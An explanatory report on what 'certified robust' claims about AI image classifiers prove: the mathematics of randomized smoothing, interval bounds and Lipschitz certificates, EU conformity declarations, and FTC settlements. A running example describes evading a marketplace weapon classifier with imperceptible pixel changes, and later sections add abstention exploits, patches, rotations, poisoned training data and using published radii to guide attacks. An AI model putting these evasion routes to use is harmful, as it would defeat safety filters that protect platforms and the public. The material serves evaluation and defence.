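# Certified robustness claims for AI products: what they prove and how regulators and courts judge them

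## Three things "certified" can mean

A vendor that prints "our AI is certified robust" on a data sheet could mean any of three things. There may be a mathematical proof about how the system behaves when its inputs change. An outside body may have issued a certificate. Or the vendor itself may have signed a legal declaration that its product meets European Union law. All three are ordinary uses of "certified", and a buyer can't tell from the claim which one applies.

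| Meaning | Who issues it | What it is about | What a buyer may assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical certificate | Whoever runs the certification method, usually the developer | One model's output on a given input, within a defined set of changes | Nobody can fool the product |
| Third-party certificate | An outside body, such as an auditor or a testing laboratory | Whether a product, process or organisation meets named criteria | Independent experts attacked the AI and it held up |
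| Declaration of conformity | The provider of the product | Whether the product meets the applicable EU requirements | A public authority approved the product |

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change, whether by accident, such as fog in front of a camera, or through an attack. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as one that identifies the system or component, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions under which it will do so and the criterion for passing. For example, a claim could say that a named image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when its pictures contain random noise of a stated severity. Most marketing would fail this standard, including the statement "Our AI is certified robust", which gives none of the four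 details.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

Suppose an online marketplace tries to block weapon sales by running every listing photo through a classifier, software that sorts pictures into categories. A seller uploads a photo of a flick knife, and the classifier catches it. The seller then changes the pixels' colour values by amounts too small to notice and uploads the photo again. This time the classifier labels it a hairbrush, and the listing goes live. The altered photo is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that an AI system gets it wrong.

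Such inputs are easy to make. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that attackers typically find them with gradient descent, the same step-by-step search that developers use to train the models. The models tend to be confident in the wrong answer, so checking for low confidence scores is not a reliable way to detect these inputs.

The risk to the marketplace depends on what the seller can do. A threat model is the defender's set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change. A seller with a copy of the classifier can calculate the most damaging pixel changes directly, while one without a copy can still upload many variants and see which go live. Either could also rotate the photo or put a sticker on the knife's handle, neither of which is a small change to the pixel values.

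Most research assumes an attacker who alters the input by a limited distance, measured across all the pixels. This assumption is attractive because such attacks are easy to construct and affect many kinds of system, and because the distance roughly tracks whether people notice the change. But Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of the image. Certificates against altered inputs also do not protect against an attacker who plants hidden behaviour in the model during training or steals the model.

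### Tested defences and proved defences

The marketplace's supplier can defend the classifier in two quite different ways and call the result robust in both cases.

One way to support a robustness claim is to change how the model learns, run known attacks against it and report how many fail. The result covers only those attacks. Cullen and colleagues recount that developers met the early single-step attacks by training models on adversarial examples, and attackers moved on to attacks with many steps. Researchers then developed defensive distillation, and attackers beat that too. An attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed, so a good score against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

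The other way is to use a certified defence, which proves that no change to an input within a given radius alters the output. If F is the classifier, x the photo and r the certified radius, then F(x′) = F(x) for every photo x′ whose distance from x is at most r. Some methods prove this outright, and others only with a stated high probability. The guarantee holds whatever technique the attacker uses, including ones not yet invented. Testing cannot establish this. But the guarantee covers only changes within the radius, and a rotated photo of the knife may lie far outside it while looking much the same to a shopper.

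A wrong answer can also be certified, because the proof covers only whether the answer changes. The classifier calls the seller's altered photo a hairbrush, and a certificate for "hairbrush" may well be available, because no small further change would move the picture into another category. Cullen and colleagues describe a deliberately useless classifier that returns the same answer for every input, so every input gets a worthless certificate. They conclude that certified guarantees today "may provide more security theater than actual security", especially for users who do not follow the technical detail.

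That goes a little far. Cullen and colleagues themselves accept that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, though they expect the marketing to undo the benefit. The case for partial guarantees is stronger than they allow. A vendor that publishes its certified accuracy, meaning the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius, has already excluded the useless classifier, because the right answers for the test inputs are known. The danger arises when a vendor advertises a model as "certified" without giving its certified accuracy and the radius.

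A supplier with a sound certificate still needs to test its product. Tests can cover rotated photos, the upload service and the other software around the model, where failures also start.

### Certificates from outside bodies, and declarations from providers

A third-party certificate is only as informative as the criteria behind it. ISO/IEC 27001, for instance, is an international standard for managing information security, so a company could hold a certificate under it even if its classifier mistakes knives for hairbrushes. A robustness audit is closer to what the buyer has in mind. Owotogbe and colleagues describe it as a structured judgement on whether the available evidence supports a particular robustness claim, within a defined scope. Audit certificates with identical wording can rest on very different evidence, because some auditors can only send queries to the system and observe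 the answers, while others can inspect the model's internal workings or read the developer's code, documents and test records.

Only the provider signs a declaration of conformity. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires one for high-risk systems, broadly those that could seriously affect people's safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 47* text, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration and must keep it up to date. The required contents, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity*, include a name and reference that allow others to identify and trace the system, and a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility". The declaration is therefore the provider's own promise, not a government approval. A provider that breaches its obligations under the Act faces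 fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's core requirements include an "appropriate" level of robustness, but *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that both the definition and the related provisions remain insufficiently specified. A provider can sign the declaration that it meets these requirements without having proved anything about a certified radius.

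The three meanings are easy to confuse partly because certification in one sense can serve as evidence for certification in another. The AI Act does not specify what form evidence of robustness must take, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes using a statistical certificate, which puts an upper limit on how often a system fails. Such a certificate might support a provider's declaration or give an outside assessor something to check, but it would not replace either the declaration or the assessment. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes a robustness certificate for the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, and explicitly warns that the document is neither an EU conformity certificate nor a conformity assessment and creates no presumption of compliance. Vendors could usefully include a similar warning with their own certificates.

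### Who polices the claim

In the United States, advertising claims are mainly the responsibility of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive, roughly, if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws and sometimes act with the FTC, as when a group of states joined its complaint against Uber over billing and cancellation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what companies tell investors, so a claim about certified robustness becomes its concern when it appears in an annual report.

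In the EU, notified bodies assess certain products before they go on sale. They are independent organisations, often private companies, designated under EU law for this task. Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that check products already on the market and can order a provider to correct or withdraw them.

### What a consent order settles

Most FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement the company accepts without a trial. Later sections rely on many of these orders, so their legal weight matters.

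According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), the commissioners may issue a complaint when they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The company can contest the complaint before an administrative law judge, who holds a trial-type hearing and issues findings of fact and conclusions of law. The full Commission can review the judge's decision, and a federal appeals court can then review the Commission's. Alternatively, the company can settle by signing an agreement in which it consents to a final order and gives up judicial review without admitting liability. The FTC then normally takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. According to JD Supra, many of the FTC's cybersecurity actions have ended in settlements in which the company agreed to change its practices and accept years of supervision.

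The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.32 Agreement* (2022) allows settlements without findings. A settling company can either admit the findings that FTC staff propose, or admit only the facts that give the agency jurisdiction and waive findings altogether.

Illusory Systems, which trades as Nomad, took the second option. The company ran software for moving cryptocurrency between different networks, and in August 2022 hackers stole $186 million from its users. The FTC alleged that its security was inadequate. In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Nomad neither admits nor denies the allegations. The agreement's "Findings" section contains only the company's identity and address, the agency's jurisdiction and a statement that the proceeding is in the public interest. Under the proposed order, Nomad must not misrepresent how far it follows secure software development practices,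 and it must obtain independent security assessments, at first after one year and then every two years for a decade. No finding in those assessments may rely primarily on statements by Nomad's management, a sensible test for any third-party certificate. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) opened the proposed order to comment until January 20, 2026.

Anyone who cites a settlement should report allegations as allegations. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an "AI-powered" marketing service called Active Listening. The payment settles charges that the firms deceived their customers, so it would be wrong to cite it as a ruling that they did.

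Once final, a consent order binds the company that signs it and, in the FTC's standard wording, "carries the force of law with respect to future actions". Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088 from January 2025, according to National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). The FTC cannot use a consent order to seek penalties from companies that took no part in the case. It can rely on an earlier case against such a company only if that case was litigated to a final order and the company actually knew that the practice was unlawful.

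In *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015), the Third Circuit considered what outsiders can learn from FTC settlements. Hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times, and Wyndham argued that it never had fair notice of the security that the law required. The court rejected that argument but agreed that the FTC's consent orders, which admit no liability and look to future conduct, "were of little use" for working out the law's specific requirements. The judges gave more weight to the complaints. Commissioners must vote on each one, so a complaint shows companies which practices they believe to be unlawful. The court found that every allegation in an earlier complaint against CardSystems Solutions had a close counterpart in the complaint against Wyndham. *Wyndham* concerned unfair security practices rather than deceptive advertising, but it makes sense to read settlements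 the same way in both areas, using the complaint to learn what the FTC objects to and the order to learn what one company agreed to do about it.

No decided case about a mathematical robustness certificate, in any court or before the FTC, is known as of December 2026, though an unreported one could exist. The law has to be inferred from cases about similar claims, such as that a product is secure, that it performs at a stated level, or that an outside body has approved it. *Bounding the Black Box* suggests that a certified failure rate may eventually become a legally recognised benchmark, but only after a legitimate public process has set acceptable thresholds. Until then, the inference needs some care because the older cases mostly concern companies accused of making false statements, whereas a robustness certificate can be true and still mislead a buyer who mistakes a proof about pixels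 for a promise about the product.

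## What a mathematical certificate proves

Suppose the marketplace's supplier certifies the classifier's answer on one listing photo. The certificate would read roughly as follows: for this photo the answer is "knife", and no change of ℓ2 length below 1.16 alters that answer, with at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure issued the certificate in error. The guarantee covers only that answer on that photo, and only changes below that ℓ2 length.

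Developers obtain such certificates in three main ways. Randomized smoothing classifies noisy copies of the photo and uses the most common label, interval bound propagation tracks the range of values each part of the network could produce, and Lipschitz methods limit how much the network's scores can change for a given change in the photo.

### Measuring a change to an image

To a computer, a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store each value on a scale from 0 to 255, which researchers shrink to a scale from 0 to 1. An altered photo is a second list of the same length. A norm is a rule that turns the differences between the two lists into a single distance:

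- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest difference in any one value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the differences.

The same radius allows very different changes under different norms. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker move every value in the picture by up to eight steps on the 255-step scale. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is more than four times as large numerically, but it limits the combined change to all the values. Spread equally, it allows about two thirds of a step per value in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and less in larger pictures. A buyer therefore can't interpret a radius, or compare two of them, without knowing the norm.

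### Randomized smoothing, step by step

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave this method its standard form. The method starts from any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier around it. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, whose answer on a photo is whatever the base classifier answers most often on noisy copies of that photo.

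1. **Add noise.** The software makes many copies of the photo and adds a random number to every colour value in each copy. The random numbers follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero with spread σ (sigma, the standard deviation). At σ = 0.5, half the full colour scale, the copies look extremely grainy.
2. **Guess the winner.** The base classifier labels a small batch of copies, 100 in the 2019 experiments. The most common label becomes the candidate.
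3. **Count the votes.** The base classifier labels a much larger batch, and the software counts the votes for the candidate. This has to be a fresh batch, because the candidate may have won the small one partly by luck.
4. **Bound the shares.** The count is only a sample, so the software calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share of the vote. The chance that this bound comes out too high is at most α (alpha), the permitted error. No other label can have more than what remains, so one minus the lower bound is a safe upper bound for the runner-up.
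5. **Calculate the radius.** If the lower bound is above one half, the formula below gives a certified radius. Otherwise the procedure abstains and issues no certificate.

The formula is:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here r is the certified radius in the ℓ2 norm, σ is the spread of the noise, p_A is the lower bound on the top label's share, and p_B is the upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 2.326, and 0.01 becomes −2.326.

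Suppose the base classifier labels about 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies "knife". The observed share is 99.3%, and with α = 0.001 the lower bound comes to about 0.99. The runner-up can then have at most 0.01. With σ = 0.5:

r = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

The radius depends heavily on how steady the classifier is under noise. With a lower bound of 0.90 it would shrink to 0.64.

According to Cohen and colleagues, a change with an ℓ2 radius of 1 could alter one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps. A radius of 1.16, spread evenly over all 150,528 values of the listing photo, would change each value by less than one step.

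### Why a vote about random noise limits a deliberate attack

When the seller alters the photo, the cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance. The cloud is wide compared with the alteration, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. The base classifier gives the same answer to any noisy picture whichever cloud it came from, so the vote can change only gradually as the alteration grows.

Cohen and colleagues considered all base classifiers that give "knife" at least 99% of the vote on the original photo, and identified the one whose vote falls fastest as the photo changes. In the worked example, a change of length 0.5 leaves that classifier with about 91% for "knife", and its vote doesn't fall to 50% until the change reaches 1.16. Every other base classifier with the same starting vote keeps at least as large a share. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger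 ℓ2 radius from the vote shares alone.

The proof makes no assumption about the base classifier's design, so the method works with very large networks. In practice, the base classifier must recognise objects in very noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't teach it to do. The 2019 team trained theirs on noisy images. Newer systems often remove the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many AI image generators, and then classify the result.

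The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 10,000 copies the same label, the lower bound is only about 0.9993, which caps the radius at 1.60 when σ is 0.5. Using 100,000 copies raises the cap to 1.91, so ten times the computing increases the maximum radius by about a fifth. More noise also raises the cap, but it obscures detail that the classifier needs.

Voting on 100,000 copies to certify one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories, took the 2019 team 110 seconds. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports about 14 seconds per input for standard smoothing with 10,000 copies on a newer graphics card. Without producing a certificate, the 2019 classifier took 0.15 seconds to process an ImageNet picture with 100 copies, but it abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

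An attacker can exploit abstention. A change just inside the certified radius may push the vote close to even, so the software declines to answer. If the marketplace publishes every listing its classifier abstains on, the seller can get the knife listed even though the proof still holds.

### What the permitted error means

Cohen et al. and Sun et al. both set α at 0.001 in their main experiments. This error rate applies to each certificate, so if the marketplace certifies a million photos, up to about 1,000 certificates may be false on average.

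A certificate is false if its stated radius is too large. To fool the classifier, an attacker would still have to find the affected photo and a change that works. "99.9% confidence" means that the random noise draws have at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate. It doesn't mean that 99.9% of attacks fail or that 99.9% of answers are right.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees must be absolute, and that lowering the rate takes many more noisy copies. The first point is fair, but the second looks weaker under the formula. With a unanimous vote among 10,000 copies, cutting the error rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 1.60 to 1.50 and needs no extra copies. The expected number of false certificates per million falls from at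 most 1,000 to at most one. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that the share of images they could certify was not very sensitive to α.

### Certified accuracy

A radius describes one photo, whereas certified accuracy describes the classifier as a whole. It counts only answers that are both correct and certified.

Say the supplier tries its classifier on 1,000 labelled photos, with these results at radius 1:

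| | Certified at radius 1 | Not certified at radius 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 620 | 160 | 780 |
| Wrong answer | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Ordinary accuracy is 78% and certified accuracy is 62%. A vendor could also truthfully report that it certified 66% of the photos, but that figure includes 40 wrong answers.

The 62% is an estimate from a sample of 1,000 photos. The 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, so the figure for all similar photos is probably between 59% and 65%. This assumes that the supplier drew the test photos at random from the kind of photo the classifier will be used on.

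Certified accuracy can also understate robustness. Many of the 160 correct but uncertified photos may withstand every small change, even though the method failed to prove it. Accuracy measured against known attacks can overstate robustness. The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures, so a vendor that publishes both lets the buyer see how much remains unknown.

### Interval bound propagation

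Interval bound propagation, which uses no random noise, starts with the range of values each pixel could take within the allowed ℓ∞ radius and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the arithmetic for one layer. If the layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W, the new range is centred on W times the original input and extends |W| times ε on either side, where ε is the radius and |W| is the same table without its minus signs. For a single unit with weights 2 and −1, inputs 0.5 and 0.3, and a radius of 0.1, the centre is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. The range extends 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 on either side, so the output must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. The software repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "knife" is higher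 than the highest possible score for every other label, the answer can't change within that radius.

The ranges contain every possible value but are often far too wide, because interval arithmetic treats values as independent even when they move together. Suppose two units both copy the same pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this build up through the layers, so a failed proof is not evidence that an attack exists.

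More precise tools replace the intervals with sloping linear bounds, which capture some of how values depend on each other. They can also split a hard problem into cases, such as a unit being switched on or off, and bound each case separately. Given enough time, a complete verifier of this kind either proves the answer stable or finds an adversarial example, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

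Whether a network can be certified depends at least as much on its training as on the verifier. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design. In each pair, a "teacher" was trained on adversarial examples in the usual way, and a "student" learned to match the teacher's answers while a second training goal kept its interval bounds narrow. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the teacher classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 72.41% under a standard set of attacks. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and the paper reports the teacher's certified accuracy as roughly zero. Ten images are a small sample for that estimate, but they do show how hard the teacher was to verify.

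The student was less accurate than the teacher on ordinary images, at 79.21%, and slightly less accurate under attack, at 68.39%. Its certified accuracy was 65.08%. A buyer therefore knows that the student's true robust accuracy on these test images is between about 65% and 68%, whereas the teacher's could be almost anything up to 72%. Whether that narrower range justifies losing nine points of ordinary accuracy depends on the product.

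The main obstacles are computing requirements and network size. Cullen and colleagues note that time and memory grow with the model, which makes bound propagation impractical for complex networks and high-dimensional data. Tools now accept more types of network than their early versions did, but they may still be unable to prove anything useful about a large network of an accepted type.

### Lipschitz methods

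A function has a Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by any distance d never moves its output by more than L × d. For a classifier, the output is the list of scores for each label. If the winning score has a large lead and the scores can change only slowly, an attacker needs a large alteration to close the gap. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, set out the resulting certificate, which in the ℓ2 norm is:

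r = (winning score − runner-up score) / (√2 × L)

The √2 accounts for the possibility that the winning score falls while the runner-up's rises. If "knife" scores 2.0, "hairbrush" scores 0.8 and L is 1, the radius is 1.2 / 1.414, or about 0.85. The software calculates the radius from the scores of a single run of the network, so the certificate has no sampling error.

A large lead proves robustness only if L is known and small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network led by 10.2 points but lost the whole lead within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L held at 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

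Keeping L small is difficult. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on L, but 30 layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a billion and a certified radius close to zero. Developers therefore keep each layer's constant at 1, often by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. They must also train the network to score the correct class well above the others, or the certified radii will be valid but tiny.

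These restrictions exclude some popular designs. Standard attention layers, the core of the transformers behind today's language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified in this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older family of image models. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because it treats the base classifier as a black box, and Sun and colleagues used it with transformers.

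The two methods are nonetheless closely related. After smoothing with noise of spread σ, the quantity Φ⁻¹(vote share) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for each label, so the gap between two labels' values can shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of change in the input. Dividing the gap by that rate gives the smoothing formula.

| | Randomized smoothing | Interval bound propagation | Lipschitz methods |
|---|---|---|---|
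| Basis of the proof | Votes on noisy copies | Range of possible values at every layer | Limit on how fast scores change |
| Type of guarantee | Holds with a stated probability | Deterministic | Deterministic |
| Usual norm | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2, sometimes ℓ∞ |
| Cost of a certificate | Thousands of runs of the network | One calculation of bounds, but exact checks can take many minutes | One run of the network |
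| Training | On noisy images, or with a separate denoiser | Special training to keep bounds narrow | Special layers and training for wide margins |
| Networks | Almost any, including very large ones | Mostly small and medium-sized | Only designs with a known, small constant |

### Errors in the proof software

"Deterministic" describes the mathematics, but a program computes the certificate, and programs have bugs and rounding errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found flaws that an attacker could exploit in the reference software for one well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the software certified a model on 98.42% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

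A common shortcut for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small. Since the formula divides by L, the certified radius comes out too large. Other techniques approach the true value from above, so their errors make the radius smaller than necessary, which is safe.

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon in July 2026. Each task combines a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so one error cancels 15 successes. The tool α,β-CROWN, which Melis and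 colleagues also used, came first, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT.

The organisers also tightened a rule about rounding. In earlier rounds they accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so two tools could report opposite results for the same property and both count as correct. In 2026 the altered input had to stay exactly within the limits. A counterexample whose output missed the target by no more than 0.0001 still earned points, but it could not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases may still produce different results on different software.

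A high ranking in this competition is evidence about a verifier and does not establish a certified accuracy for any classifier that a vendor has checked with it.

### Published results

The figures below come from research models. They include the strongest results in three recent comparisons and a 2019 result as a starting point. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 categories.

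| Dataset | Norm and radius | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | Interval-based training | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Interval-based training | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet, a Lipschitz network | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
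| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | Interval-based training | 40.06% | 28.19% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
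| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 (2019) | 57% | 37% | Cohen and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Smoothing with a denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | Sun and colleagues |

The ImageNet results at radius 1 allow the most direct comparison. Smoothing's certified accuracy has risen from 37% to 52.4% since 2019. That gain is larger than the sampling error in the older figure, which was measured on only 500 images and could be off by about four points either way. The best Lipschitz network reaches 22.4%, with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A vendor that insists on a deterministic proof at this radius therefore gives up more than half the certified accuracy. The gap between the two methods is much smaller on CIFAR-10's small images.

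Accuracy and certified accuracy must come from the same model. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for their two radii, and their 57.0% ordinary accuracy comes from the model for the much smaller radius. A data sheet that paired it with the certificates at radius 1 would combine results from two different models. The same problem arises in smoothing when models use different noise levels. The σ = 0.5 model in the last row certifies 34.8% of images at radius 1.5 but none at radius 2. A σ = 1 model certifies 24.0% at radius 2, but it classifies only 56.0% of images correctly without an attack.

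Sun and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off with a second smoothed network that chooses the noise level for each image. The final radius is the smaller of two distances, the one within which the choice of noise stays the same and the one within which the answer does. After further training, their system certifies 60.6% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1. The best fixed-noise models in the same comparison certify more at both radii, 64.4% and 52.4%. However, Sun and colleagues' single system performs reasonably at both small and medium radii, though it takes about 60% more computing.

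Small leads in these comparisons deserve little weight. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues' method scored 28.19% against the nearest rival's 27.88%, but it scored only 27.68% in another experiment with slightly different settings. Training data can matter more than the method. Adding AI-generated images to the training set raised one LipNeXt model's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at the smallest radius.

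*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Instead of relying on ordinary vote counting, the method passes the noise through a simplified, locally linear version of the network and fits a convenient probability distribution to the result. Both steps are approximations, so before comparing 76.1% with the older figure, a buyer should ask the vendor for a proof that neither can make the radius too large.

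## Whether the certificate covers the product being sold

A certificate can be mathematically sound and still not apply to the product a customer buys. The customer can check whether the certificate covers the changes an attacker would make, whether the certified answers are right, whether the product runs the model that the supplier certified, and whether the version, preprocessing and arithmetic are the same.

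### The type of change

The certificate on the listing photo has an ℓ2 radius of 1.16. Many published attacks instead limit the largest change to any single colour value, which is the ℓ∞ norm, so the buyer has to convert. The worst case is an attacker who moves all 150,528 values by the same amount. That change stays within the radius only if each value moves by less than:

1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003

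On the 255-step scale, this is about 0.76 of one grey level. Image files store whole steps, so an attacker who changes every value must change each by at least one step. The smallest such change has an ℓ2 length of 1.52, which is outside the certificate's range. Changing every value by eight steps, a common research benchmark, has a length of about 12.2. Such attacks may still fail, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

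Cullen and colleagues give the general rule as the second of their two theorems. Take a certificate of radius r in the ℓp norm, for an input with d values. Against an attacker limited in the ℓq norm, the guarantee reaches only as far as:

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r

With p = 2 and q = ∞, the factor is 1/√d, as in the calculation above. With p = 2 and q = 1, the factor is 1, so the certificate covers any set of changes whose sizes add up to less than 1.16. A vendor that quotes a radius without its norm could therefore be off by a factor of 388 on a photo of this size.

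Stickers and patches easily exceed the size of change that a certificate covers. Turning a single black pixel white moves its three color values from 0 to 1, a change of ℓ2 length 1.73. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites printed eyeglasses that fooled facial recognition and patches that made a stop sign read as a speed limit. Neither attack has to keep pixel changes small.

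Rotating the photo by a few degrees also changes thousands of pixel values at once. Researchers can certify some rotations by limiting the angle instead of the pixel values, but that takes a separate proof. Proofs of this kind don't cover poisoned training data, because they start from the finished network. If someone added photos of red-handled knives labelled as hairbrushes to the training set, the classifier may label every red-handled knife a hairbrush, and the software may certify each of those answers.

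### A stable answer can be the wrong one

A certificate doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the input, because a wrong answer can also carry a certificate. Cullen and colleagues' first theorem addresses this point. The problem rarely arises in research papers, where the test images come with correct labels, but a marketplace has no such label for a new listing.

Suppose the seller starts from a knife photo that the classifier certifies as "knife" at radius 1.16. Any photo it certifies as "hairbrush" at the same radius must be at least 2.32 away, since the two protected regions can't overlap. Spread evenly over the whole photo, a change of 2.32 shifts each pixel value by about one and a half steps on the 0–255 scale, which nobody would notice. If the seller finds such a photo, the marketplace receives what still looks like a knife, certified as "hairbrush" at the same radius as the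 original.

Mangal and colleagues consider a system that checks every input and returns its model's answer only if it can certify that answer at radius ε. They prove that no input that passes this check is an adversarial example. An attacker can move the original input by at most ε, so the original lies within ε of the input the system received. The certificate guarantees the same answer everywhere within that distance, so the attacker's change did not alter the model's answer.

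Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the attacker. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer is safe from an attacker who stays within the certified distance. The seller has no reason to stay within that distance, and even if the seller does, the classifier may have been wrong about the original photo.

Mangal and colleagues also prove that no attacker who stays within the radius can push the model's expected accuracy below its certified accuracy. The proof assumes that inputs with different true labels lie at least twice the radius apart, and that the true label doesn't change within the radius. These assumptions are reasonable for knives and hairbrushes, but less obviously so for software that sorts borderline medical scans into two categories.

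Showing certificates to customers can also help attackers. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker can use the radius to rule out inputs where no adversarial example exists, which narrows the search. They recommend restricting certificates to people with trusted access to the model. A vendor can publish certified accuracy for a whole test set without returning a radius to everyone who uploads a photo.

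### The certified model and the shipped model

A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists this as a key limitation of its method, which is unsuitable when the output must match the original model's, as in physics simulations.

A supplier might certify its classifier with 10,000 noisy copies per photo and then ship the base classifier, which runs once per upload. The certificate would then not cover the product. Suppliers have a strong incentive to do this because, at the 14 seconds per input that Sun and colleagues reported for 10,000 copies, a marketplace with a million uploads a day would need about 160 graphics cards running continuously.

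A supplier could also ship a smoothed classifier that votes over fewer noisy copies of each upload and gives customers no certificate for individual uploads. Its certified accuracy on test photos would still be relevant, provided that the supplier checks how often the smaller vote gives a different answer or none. But that figure would only be a statistic about similar photos. It may also be rough because, as Hu and colleagues note, smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations have used 1,000 images or fewer.

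Mangal and colleagues distinguish between certifying a model's results on a test set and certifying each input it receives in use, and buyers should ask which one a vendor means. The researchers think smoothing requires too much computation to certify each input in use. They prefer Lipschitz methods for this because the developer can calculate the Lipschitz constant in advance.

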